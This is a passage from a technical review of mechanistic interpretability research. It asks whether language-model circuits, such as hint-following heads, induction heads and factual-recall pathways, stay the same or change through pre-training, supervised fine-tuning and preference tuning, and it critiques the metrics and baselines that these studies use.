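Circuits can therefore overlap little even when the mechanism is unchanged. Makou and colleagues extracted separate circuits for rare and common words and tested the edges that appeared for only one group of words. Adding one group's edges to a shared core helped with the other groups 81% to 97% as much as with that group. The researchers also confirmed that their tests could detect a real difference, using small transformers they had trained to follow two different rules depending on a cue. This is good evidence that, for copying, the different circuits did the same job.

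Pairs of Mahale's circuits tended to be right on a similar number of examples, but they were right on the same examples hardly more often than chance would predict. This differs from what Makou and colleagues found, but the results are compatible because many of Mahale's circuits performed badly, and Mahale varied the method while Makou and colleagues mostly kept it fixed. Together, the results mean that overlap can't settle whether two circuits are equivalent.

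Several circuits may explain the same behavior equally well, and how much this matters depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to stop a model from following hints needs a circuit that works in the current checkpoint, even if others work too. The claim that fine-tuning *moved* a mechanism requires more evidence, because two equally good circuits could have been present all along.

### Running the old circuit in the new model

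Researchers can avoid part of this problem by keeping the old list of components or edges and measuring its faithfulness in the new checkpoint. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the formula

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything overwritten by values from a contrasting prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

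Fine-tuning can also change the denominator of the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model's preference was 4, the circuit alone gave 3, and the empty circuit gave 0, so faithfulness was 0.75. If fine-tuning raises the full model to 8 and the old circuit to 4, while the empty circuit stays at 0, faithfulness falls to 0.5 even though the circuit now contributes more. Researchers should report the raw values alongside faithfulness and compare the old circuit with one extracted from the new checkpoint.

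Rai and colleagues made this kind of comparison between variants of a task rather than between checkpoints. They counted a circuit as failing on another variant only if it performed worse than that variant's own circuit by more than the variation from resampling the test prompts. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. The overlap between two circuits predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

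A circuit with high faithfulness can contain more than one mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic with a task about which object is in which box, they found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Similarly, a large circuit from the old checkpoint might pass a faithfulness test in the new one because it happens to include parts of a new mechanism.

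The test can also be too lenient. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, not only those the extraction method chose. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Exchanging activations and weights

Activation patching between checkpoints can show which internal differences affect behaviour. It runs the same prompt through both models, whereas ordinary patching compares two prompts in one model (*Weight Patching*, 2026).

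*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced the technique of copying activations from one model into another to explain why Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, was better at keeping track of objects in boxes. Goat used the same mechanism as Llama, with some additional components. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the answer from Goat into Llama was enough for Llama to match Goat's performance.

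This locates a useful difference in the activations, but not necessarily in the heads' weights, because the heads may have produced better outputs only because they received better inputs from earlier layers. To separate these possibilities, a researcher can copy the heads' weights and let the heads compute new outputs inside the other model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) does this with early and late checkpoints from pre-training. Giving the early checkpoints the weights of one mature head reversed their preference for the wrong answer, so the head's learned weights already worked in those checkpoints. A failed transplant is harder to interpret, because the head may depend on changes elsewhere in the model. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) refines the technique by using the fine-tuned weights for only some components and some token positions.

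The result also depends on what is copied. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in one clearly interpretable plane of its activations raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying along a small set of directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0%, so the plane accounted for little of the gain.

Copying in the other direction helps test whether an old explanation still holds. If the researchers put the original model's hint-following heads into the fine-tuned model and its answers don't change, fine-tuning has probably not altered those heads in a way that matters for these prompts.

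### Frozen and refitted readouts

Testing a probe requires labelled examples and activations from both checkpoints. Suppose a probe for hint-following is 95% accurate on the original model and 70% accurate on the fine-tuned one without retraining, while a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model reaches 93%. Retraining then recovers 23 of the 25 points lost, the same pattern that Duan found. Both probes should be trained on the same amount of data, or the difference in accuracy will partly reflect the difference in data.

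A shift in the activations can cause such a loss. If a linear probe scores an activation $h$ as $w \cdot h + b$ and fine-tuning adds the same vector $c$ to every activation, every score changes by $w \cdot c$. The probe still ranks the examples correctly, but its old threshold may now misclassify some of them. If fine-tuning rotates the activations instead, the ranking can change too. As with any probe, neither result shows whether the model uses the information.

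Researchers can apply a frozen sparse autoencoder to the new activations and measure how much worse its reconstructions become. Comparing it with a refitted autoencoder is harder, because two autoencoders can divide the same activations into different features. Researchers should therefore train two autoencoders on the original model to see how much they differ without any fine-tuning. A crosscoder avoids having to match features between two autoencoders afterwards.

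### When components and algorithm come apart

Because later layers receive only the sum in the residual stream, it matters little which head adds a particular vector, and another head can take over the job. Conversely, a head can stay important while its effect changes. For the hint-following heads, the possibilities are:

| | Same algorithm | Different algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Same components | The same heads copy the suggested letter into the answer. | The same heads attend to the suggested letter but now make it less likely. |
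| Different components | Other heads copy the suggested letter into the answer. | Other parts of the model produce the answer from what it knows, without copying. |

Chen and colleagues use a similar division in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They combine a measure of how far a circuit has moved with a measure of how well circuits from different samples of the same task agree. That agreement indicates whether the mechanism is consistent at one checkpoint, but it can't show that the algorithm is the same as before, since a model could consistently follow hints before fine-tuning and consistently avoid them afterwards.

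The top-right case is the easiest to miss. Many extraction methods rank components by the absolute size of their effect, so heads that start to oppose the hint can stay in the circuit. Running the old circuit may not reveal the change either. If $m$ is the preference for the suggested letter, it may fall from 4 to −4 in the full model and from 3 to −3 in the circuit, which leaves faithfulness at 0.75. To detect the reversal, a researcher has to check the sign of the effect, for instance by changing the suggested letter and seeing whether the heads make the new letter more or less likely.

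## Circuits during pre-training and continued pre-training

Continued training can change a circuit even when the objective and the mix of text stay the same, because a partly trained model is still improving. The Lucas critique gives no reason to expect this change, since the regime is the same. Researchers need to know how large the change is, because a circuit that changes after fine-tuning might have changed as much without it.

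### New heads, same algorithm

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models. Each model processed 300 billion tokens, and its developers released 154 checkpoints. The researchers traced circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four simple tasks:

- the Mary and John task
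- choosing "he" or "she" for a named person
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- matching a verb to its subject

At each checkpoint they searched for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

Individual attention heads gained and lost functions during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for counting upwards (from 11 to 12, say) stopped doing so just as a head in layer 11 started. The model's performance on the tasks held up throughout.

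To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the model solved the Mary and John task at the end of training. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others use this to steer attention away from John. A last group copies Mary into the answer or makes John less likely. For each step, the researchers then calculated

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of the heads of the expected type}}{\text{effect of all heads that could feed this step}}.$$

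They reclassified the heads at every checkpoint, so a new head counted if it did the same job. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. These shares did not change dramatically when heads swapped roles.

This is good evidence that one algorithm persisted even as different heads came to carry it out. But it covers only one of the four tasks, and the measurements begin once every type of head is present, so they don't cover what the model did before that. With a share of 50%, heads that nobody has classified could also play a large part. The lists of components changed more than the algorithm did, especially in the two smallest models, and the circuit for "he" and "she" changed considerably even late in training. Tigges and colleagues warn that the results may differ for harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching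 the answer.

Later work covers longer runs and more model families. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model, through about 4 trillion tokens of training. They measured what share of the components in a single prompt's circuit recur across prompts for the same task. This share was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, so a circuit averaged over a task may describe individual prompts less well as training goes on. But the model's accuracy was close to chance for most of the run, so there was little task performance for the circuits to explain.

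*Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) takes a coarser approach, bypassing layers and measuring the response in five pre-training runs. The ranking of layers by importance was similar at nearby checkpoints, but individual responses still shifted, with the large changes concentrated in a minority of layers. These results are not evidence about particular circuits, but they fit the pattern in Pythia, where the broad organisation was more stable than the parts.

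### Rapid turnover behind factual recall

Developers often update what a model knows through continual pre-training, which resumes next-word prediction on new text. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested how well this works on the chat models OLMo 7B, Llama 8B and Llama 1B. They chose 100 people and places and collected 9,171 Wikipedia articles about them from OLMo's training data. They replaced each article with its latest revision, so that the facts were new but the style was familiar. They trained the models for ten epochs, using LoRA on the query and value matrices, so the MLP weights stayed fixed.

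All three models got steadily better at predicting the articles, but their scores on questions about the articles didn't improve as steadily. With plain LoRA, OLMo's average score rose from 41% to 45% after two epochs, then fell to 35% by the tenth. Llama 1B's score rose from 30% to 40%, while its accuracy on unrelated tasks fell from 50% to 26%.

Mousavi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the circuits of Llama 1B. They filled in the sentence "The name of the current head of state of {} is" with 16 countries and, at each epoch, defined the circuit as the 50,000 edges with the largest estimated effects. After the first epoch, the circuit had lost most of its original edges, and the overlap with the original circuit kept falling. They conclude that training keeps rewriting the pathways behind factual recall.

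Their own results give reason to doubt this. They ran only the original circuit's edges in the later checkpoints and counted how often the right token was among the top ten predictions. The original edges did best in the last epochs, when their overlap with the current circuit was low. If training had dismantled the original circuit, its performance should have dropped. Either the original edges kept working alongside the new ones, or the extraction method was selecting from several circuits that could perform the task.

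The study also lacks the repeat baseline needed for such a comparison. Its five extraction runs hardly differed, but they used the same 16 countries, so they don't measure how much the circuit would vary with other prompts. Makou and colleagues' repeat baseline for a Pythia model of similar size was only 0.39.

Another problem is that the circuit analysis mostly concerns facts that the update didn't change. Twelve of the 16 heads of state had been in office since 2022 or earlier, so the new articles contained little new information about them. Three others, those of the USA, Poland and Ireland, took office after 2 January 2025, the stated download date for the articles. The analysis may still reveal side effects of training, but it's weak evidence about how the model stores or loses new facts.

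It is also unclear whether the data matched. The circuits came from Llama, whose training data Meta hasn't published, but the articles came from OLMo's training data. All the models had also been through chat training, so the researchers changed the training regime when they trained them on plain articles without a chat format.

### Whether the studies conflict

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) had earlier used the same extraction method in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* and got a more reassuring result. They trained four small models, including GPT-2 small, on invented biographies and compared the circuit at each checkpoint with the final one. The overlap rose throughout training, quickly at first and then more slowly. They interpret this as a circuit forming and then settling while the model refines the computations inside it.

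A circuit's overlap with its final version can rise while its overlap with the original falls, even if the circuit isn't settling. Suppose training replaces ten of a circuit's 100 original edges with new ones every epoch. After ten epochs, the Jaccard index with the original circuit has fallen from 1 to 0, and the index with the final circuit has risen from 0 to 1. The circuit changed at a constant rate throughout, so neither curve's direction shows whether it was settling. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints would be more informative.

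Ou and colleagues have better evidence than the direction of the curve. In GPT-2 small, they ran lists of edges from before and after the point where the rise slowed, at epoch seven, in every checkpoint. The later lists ended up performing 54% better on average. So the layout of the circuit mattered, and most of the useful rearrangement was over by epoch seven. However, their circuits were large, with 8,000 edges, or about a quarter of GPT-2 small.

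The Pythia and Llama studies largely agree on components, since both found that the parts of a circuit change. Tigges and colleagues also tested the algorithm, but Mousavi and colleagues did not. The tasks also differ in where the answer comes from. In the Mary and John task, the answer is in the prompt, and the same procedure works for any pair of names, whereas the name of a head of state has to come from the weights. A model could keep one procedure for recalling facts (identify the country, look up the office-holder, pass the name on) while training changes what the lookup returns and which heads deliver it.

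None of these studies applied the Pythia test, which reclassifies heads by function at every checkpoint, to factual recall during an update. Until someone does, the turnover of edges in Llama is a reason to distrust an old list of them, but not yet to think that the model recalls facts in a new way.

### Induction heads and a change of role

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, have been studied longer than any other mechanism in language models. According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During the same period, models become much better at using earlier text, which the researchers measured by comparing the prediction error on the 500th token of a passage with the error on the 50th.

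To test whether the heads' formation caused the new ability or only coincided with it, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the copying, which normally takes two. One-layer models then gained the ability, which they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. Disabling the heads in a finished model couldn't have shown this, because that tests only whether the model needs them now.

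Many researchers came to treat induction heads as the main explanation of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which produce a compact encoding of a task such as "give the opposite of this word". Adding this encoding to a prompt with useless examples is usually enough to make the model perform the task.

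In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and function vector heads around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). The researchers then disabled each kind in 12 finished models, leaving the strongest heads of the other kind intact. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads hurt learning from ten examples about as little as disabling random heads did, while disabling function vector heads hurt it badly. On the older measure from the 2022 work, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token and the 50th, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. The disagreement with that work was therefore partly about the definition of "in-context learning".

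Many function vector heads were strong induction heads earlier in training, but no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may help the model learn a better mechanism that then replaces it, though some function vector heads never showed much induction. Or the heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads over more uses. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the damage from disabling function vector heads that show little induction.

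They disabled heads only in finished models, so they didn't directly observe a model relying less on induction as it trained. Model size also matters, since the two kinds of head were about equally important in the 70-million-parameter model. Still, someone who labelled one of these changing heads at step 2,000 would have had the wrong label for most of the run. The claim that a model contains heads that continue repeated sequences holds up much better than the claim that those heads explain how it learns from examples.

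The ability itself can also fade. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Singh and colleagues (2023) in which transformers trained on synthetic data first used the examples in the prompt, then switched to answers stored in their weights while the training loss was still falling. A model can therefore stop relying on a mechanism even when the training objective stays the same.

### The case for studying training itself

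Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI has to study how training produces mechanisms, not just describe finished models. Most circuit research establishes what one checkpoint computes, but not why the model came to compute it that way or whether another run would do the same. They cite the Pythia results as a warning that the level of description matters. If the components in a circuit keep changing, "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an incidental feature of one checkpoint. They argue that a theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays constant, which researchers can find only by comparing checkpoints and runs.

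One of their examples is neurons that respond to a single output class, which once looked like a promising way to understand networks. Later studies found that these neurons harm performance, and then that they are left over from early training. A researcher with only the final checkpoint could have described the neurons accurately but still have badly misjudged their importance.

In terms of the ridge regression example, Biderman and colleagues want the formula that gives the weights for any correlation, not just one set of weights. Scaling laws provide something like this for a model's overall loss, which they predict from model size and computing power, but nothing comparable exists for circuits. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs is retrospective, because researchers analyse the finished mechanism and then look for traces of it in earlier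 checkpoints.

People who work on safety may object that they can't wait for such a theory, because companies are deploying models now and fixes applied after training already reduce harm. Biderman and colleagues accept that these fixes are often necessary, but blame recurring failures, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), on the habit of patching finished models. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because there is no leading commercial model built without relying on such patches to compare against.

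The objection is strongest for a team that monitors a single deployed model, because the team can extract the circuit again after every update without a theory of training. It would need such a theory to predict, before an update, whether the old circuit will still work.

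## Circuits under supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually changes the conditions a model is trained under, so circuits that suited the old conditions may change. Early studies mostly found that circuits stayed the same, but later studies, which used harder tasks and finer measurements, found substantial change. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured and what they trained the models to do.

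### Evidence that circuits persist

The best-known example uses a task about objects in boxes. A prompt describes seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations, Goat-7B on arithmetic problems with LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same problems without LoRA. None of this training was about boxes, but fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%.

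The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B and ran the same heads in all four models, replacing every other head's output with its average:

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the original 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

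Random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right. In Goat, the original heads alone did better than the full Llama-7B model did before fine-tuning.

The heads also kept their functions. Some find the right object's position in the list, others pass that position to the last token, and a group of 40 uses it to fetch the object. To check this, the researchers ran a second prompt with different boxes and objects and copied the heads' outputs into the run on the first prompt. If the heads carry a position, the model should then name the object in the first prompt that has the same position as the right answer in the second. On this test, the position heads did about as well or better in the fine-tuned models than in Llama-7B. The heads that fetch the object became more accurate after fine-tuning.

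The circuit looked less stable when it was extracted afresh from Goat. The new circuit had 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72 (75%), but the Jaccard index was only 0.28. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning added heads that do the same jobs, but it may have added fewer than this comparison suggests. Their method ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep. They started with 90 in Llama and 200 in Goat before removing redundant ones, so much of the growth reflects their own choice. Goat's 175 heads also reached 77% when run in the original Llama-7B, compared with 66% for Llama's own circuit, so at least some of the "added" heads were already useful before fine-tuning.

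Training on the task itself can also leave a circuit in place. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences from the Mary and John task for up to 100 epochs. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one rose from 3.55 to 26.83. The original circuit alone produced about 80% of the preference after one epoch and 98% after 100. Most of the improvement came from the same heads performing the same functions more strongly. One backup head, which normally copies the right name only when the main heads fail, began copying it all the time. The heads that work against the right name also grew stronger.

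A mechanism can survive when the behaviour it produced disappears. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, argue that fine-tuning often puts a thin "wrapper" around an ability the model already has. They trained small transformers to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar, mostly the letter "a", and then fine-tuned them to count "b". In one version, every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more "b" than "a". A model can solve this by counting the a's and adding one:

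$$\text{answer} = g\big(f(x)\big), \qquad f(x) = \text{number of a's}, \qquad g(n) = n + 1.$$

Here $f$ is the old ability and $g$ is the wrapper. After gentle fine-tuning, the models stopped reporting the number of a's, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and damaged the new one. A linear probe could usually still read this number from the activations.

Jain and colleagues also retrained the models on the original task to see how quickly the old ability returned. Recovery took 100 to 1,000 steps if pre-training had included plenty of b's, and about 3,000 if it had included hardly any. A model that had only ever learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The wrapper account was meant mainly for models that had seen hardly any b's, and their head start over this model was rather small.

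Their test on more natural text used small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, and with one method the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a control model trained without twists. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the share rose to 44% or 56% for the fine-tuned models, depending on the learning rate, and to 31% for the control.

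The learning rate also affected how much survived. At a rate ten times higher, the probes lost some accuracy in models that had seen few b's. In a transformer whose weights the researchers had built by hand from a counting program, attention moved away from the old letter only when the rate was high and the data did not let the model use the old count as a shortcut. What survived therefore did so partly because training was gentle, as with the leftover weight in the ridge example.

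Something similar may happen in chat models. Gupta and colleagues found that the attention heads responsible for hint-following already exist in base models, and that about 200 generic assistant examples are enough to activate them in chat format.

### Evidence that circuits change

Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small on wrong answers, with the same number of sentences and the same learning rate. In one dataset the last word was the repeated name, as in "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Mark". The model's preference for the right name fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs.

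The heads that had copied the right name now promoted the repeated one and made the right one less likely. The heads that had opposed the right name also reversed. Disabling the heads that had steered attention away from the repeated name now made little difference. The old circuit still included mostly the right heads, but its description of what they did was wrong.

In another dataset, the last word was a name that did not appear earlier in the sentence. The copying heads lost their ability to copy, mainly because earlier heads now steered attention away from both names. After three epochs, an accuracy test could miss this damage. In one example, the model still ranked Mary first, which the test would count as a success, but Mary scored 21.70 and Elizabeth 21.40, with other names that weren't in the prompt close behind.

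Retraining on the correct answers restored the original mechanisms in both cases, and Chhabra and colleagues call this recovery neuroplasticity. But training on correct answers strengthens the same heads even in an undamaged model, so the recovery doesn't show that the mechanisms had stayed dormant.

The models could already do all these tasks at least fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks that models did badly before fine-tuning, such as continuing number sequences and finding least common multiples. Pythia-1.4B got 47% of additions and subtractions right with numbers up to 100 and 10% with numbers up to 500. It scored between 16% and 40% on the other four tasks. The largest LoRA they tried raised accuracy to between 70% and 99%.

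Wang and colleagues extracted a circuit at each of a series of checkpoints. If $c_k$ components or edges changed between checkpoint $k-1$ and checkpoint $k$, and the first circuit had $N$ of them, the average change per step is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{nN}.$$

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of components. Early layers changed little, most edge changes were in the middle layers, and the changes became smaller as training went on. Edges also changed more than components under full fine-tuning and in two bigger models, the larger of which has 6.7 billion parameters.

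They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes a circuit's edges rather than its components, and they attribute the difference from earlier work to the choice of tasks. GPT-2 already gets about 98% on the Mary and John task, so fine-tuning can strengthen a mechanism that already works. That explanation is plausible, but the gap between component and edge changes is partly a result of how they are measured. A component belongs to the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does, so a head with 20 edges can lose 19 of them and still count as unchanged.

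To check that their circuits weren't just noise, Wang and colleagues altered some of the examples and extracted the circuits again. They found much more overlap in trained models than in a randomly initialised one. But they didn't use the variation between extractions as a baseline for the changes during fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of those changes training caused.

### Movement in larger models

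Chen and colleagues, in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B through ten epochs of SFT. Each model learned a target task while a second term in the loss preserved its answers on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The components were individual weight matrices, such as the query matrix of one head. For an edge from component $i$ to component $j$, the effect is the absolute change in the model's output when the researchers patch that edge:

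$$I_{ij} = \big|L(x \mid \mathrm{do}(i \to j)) - L(x)\big|.$$

The circuit distance between two checkpoints, with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, adds up the changes in these effects:

$$CD = \sum_{(i,j)} \big|I_{ij}^{\theta} - I_{ij}^{\theta'}\big|.$$

Chen and colleagues then scale it by the largest range of effects, so that tasks are comparable. In Mistral-7B, the distances from the original weights, in units of $10^{-5}$, were:

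| Target task | Accuracy before SFT | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | below 40% | 1.89 | 0.98 |
| Arithmetic | below 40% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| True-or-false logic | below 40% | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | above 70% | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| Filling a blank with the right noun | above 70% | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | above 70% | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Attention changed more than the MLP blocks in every task but the last. It changed less in tasks that the model already did well. Even when Chen and colleagues restricted each task to 500 examples that the model already answered correctly, the attention distances for the last three tasks were still between 0.80 and 1.06. Accuracy on these examples fell by three to seven points, so the training disturbed abilities that had seemed complete.

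Preserving other tasks increased the movement. With induction as the target, the attention distance rose from 1.43 with no other task to preserve to 1.85 with ten. The amount of training data had little effect. On the Mary and John task, the distance was 1.57 with 500 examples and 1.50 with 100,000.

These distances lack their most important baseline, the distance between repeated extractions from a single checkpoint. The closest measure is what Chen and colleagues call circuit stability, the rank correlation between edge effects measured on two random fifths of the data. For induction, it was 0.63 before any training, so two extractions from the same weights already differed noticeably. But a rank correlation can't be subtracted from a sum of differences, so we can't use it to calculate how much of the distance is noise.

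In one run, the distance for induction was 1.25 after the first epoch and 1.35 after the tenth. Either a large, constant amount of noise or a rapid change at the start would produce this pattern. Accuracy also swung sharply in the first epoch, so some of the change was almost certainly real.

Noise may also explain part of the gap between attention and MLP blocks. On arithmetic, stability was 0.45 for attention and 0.66 for MLP blocks, so attention effects varied more from sample to sample even at a fixed checkpoint. Attention also has many more edges, which alone would make a plain sum larger, but values as small as $10^{-5}$ suggest that the reported figures are averages.

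Even a perfectly measured distance wouldn't show whether the model had adopted a new algorithm. Suppose a circuit has three edges, which raise the score of the right answer by 3, 2 and 1:

| Change during fine-tuning | New effects | Circuit distance before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Every edge becomes twice as strong | 6, 4, 2 | 6 |
| The strongest and weakest edges trade places | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| Every edge now lowers the score | −3, −2, −1 | 0 |

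The largest distance comes from the case where the mechanism is the same but stronger, which resembles GPT-2 after training on right answers. The complete reversal has a distance of zero because the formula uses the absolute size of each effect. Something close to a complete reversal happened when GPT-2 learned to repeat Mark's name.

Chen and colleagues didn't test what the components did before and after they moved, whereas Tigges and colleagues ran that test in the Pythia models. The results for Mistral and Llama are therefore a good reason to distrust an old list of edge effects, but they don't show whether the models solve the tasks in a new way.

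### Training only the old circuit

Chen and colleagues also tested whether training only a task's original circuit works better than training components chosen at random. They trained Mistral-7B in three ways: updating all the weights, only the 800 components (about a fifth of the total) that were most important in the original model, or 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices.

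On arithmetic, both restricted methods did better than full training, but training the located components was not substantially better than training random ones. The benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights. Chen and colleagues also measured conflict, roughly the number of places where the circuits for the target task and the preserved task require shared components to behave in incompatible ways. Training the located components reduced conflict compared with full training, but hardly more than training random components did.

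Their explanation is that the original circuit omits components that become important later. If so, a larger circuit should help. They report that located components begin to outperform random ones as the circuit grows, but their figures barely support this. For circuits of 500 to 4,000 components, accuracy on arithmetic was 71% to 76% with located components and 72% to 75% with random ones. The size they recommend, 3,000 to 3,500 components, is nearly 80% of the model, although a circuit is supposed to be a small part of it.

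Training only the components located after a full fine-tuning run worked better, improving accuracy on both arithmetic and the preserved task. This result supports the researchers' explanation, but they report it only for arithmetic. A developer would also have to complete the full run before learning which components to train.

Wang and colleagues report compatible results. Their method gives more trainable parameters to the five layers whose circuit edges change most during fine-tuning. In the smaller of their two configurations, it beat choosing five layers at random on all five main tasks, by 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points. They present this as a way for circuit analysis to improve fine-tuning, but the method finds the layers by comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning, so it too requires a fine-tuning run first.

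Circuits already found for simpler tasks may sometimes be enough to choose layers. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, Wang and colleagues chose layers using the addition/subtraction and multiplication/division circuits. The model reached 65.5%, compared with 67.2% using the two-step task's own circuit and 62.3% using random layers.

### Why localisation looks better on factual tasks

Many published methods for editing facts or removing knowledge report that locating the right components helps greatly. Chen and colleagues attribute the conflict with their own results to the type of task, because factual tasks rely more on MLP blocks. The circuits for two factual tasks contained 41% and 56% of the model's MLP matrices, compared with 6% for induction and 9% for reversing a list. The MLP distance was also smaller for the factual tasks, at 0.46 and 0.41 compared with 0.84 and 0.74.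 If the relevant parts move less, a circuit found before training better indicates which components matter afterwards.

To test this, they trained Mistral-7B to unlearn either hazardous biological knowledge or induction while preserving its answers on OpenBookQA. "Forgetting" in the table is the share of wrong answers on the task that the model was supposed to unlearn:

| Components trained | Biology: forgetting | Biology: OpenBookQA accuracy | Induction: forgetting | Induction: OpenBookQA accuracy |
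|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Located components beat random ones by about two points on both measures for biology and by less than one point for induction. The direction of this difference fits the explanation, but the difference is small and comes from only one task of each kind. Wrong answers are also weak evidence of forgetting, as Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning showed.

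Chen and colleagues call the success of localisation on factual tasks an "illusion of effectiveness". The phrase is a little misleading, because by their own account the old circuit does help on those tasks, though it would be a mistake to assume that it helps equally with skills that depend on attention.

### Why some circuits last longer than others

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Those that found persistence mostly tested whether the old circuit could still do the task, while those that found change tested whether a newly extracted circuit, or the size of each edge's effect, matched the old one. Both findings can be true of the same model. In Goat, for example, the old circuit had a faithfulness of 0.89 but a Jaccard index of only 0.28 with the new one.

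The model's initial ability at the task explains more of it. Fine-tuning can strengthen a mechanism only if a working one already exists. This fits both Wang and colleagues' explanation and the smaller attention distances for tasks that Mistral already did well. But initial ability isn't enough to protect a circuit. GPT-2 had nearly perfect accuracy on the Mary and John task, yet five epochs of training on wrong answers reversed its main heads.

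That experiment is close to a controlled test of the Lucas critique, because Chhabra and colleagues kept the model, the number of sentences and the learning rate the same and varied only the text. The circuit grew stronger when the old mechanism gave the right answer, but when the training data made that answer wrong, the copying heads either reversed or stopped copying.

In another dataset, they changed the name in the middle of the sentence ("Tim gave flowers to Rebecca"), so the answer was still a name from earlier in the prompt. They found no significant change in the mechanism. Whether the mechanism changed depended more on what the training rewarded than on how much training there was. The box task fits this pattern, since arithmetic training did not penalize Llama for tracking positions. However, GPT-2 small is a very small model, and ordinary SFT rarely teaches a model the opposite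 of what it has learned.

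## Circuits under preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Unlike supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) depends only on how two answers compare. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ a frozen copy from before training, DPO minimises

$$-\log S\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right),$$

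where $S$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss flattens out once the preferred answer has gained enough ground on the other. That can happen long before the model loses the ability to produce the rejected answer, so DPO has little reason to dismantle an old mechanism if a small adjustment keeps it quiet.

### A toxic ability that DPO left in place

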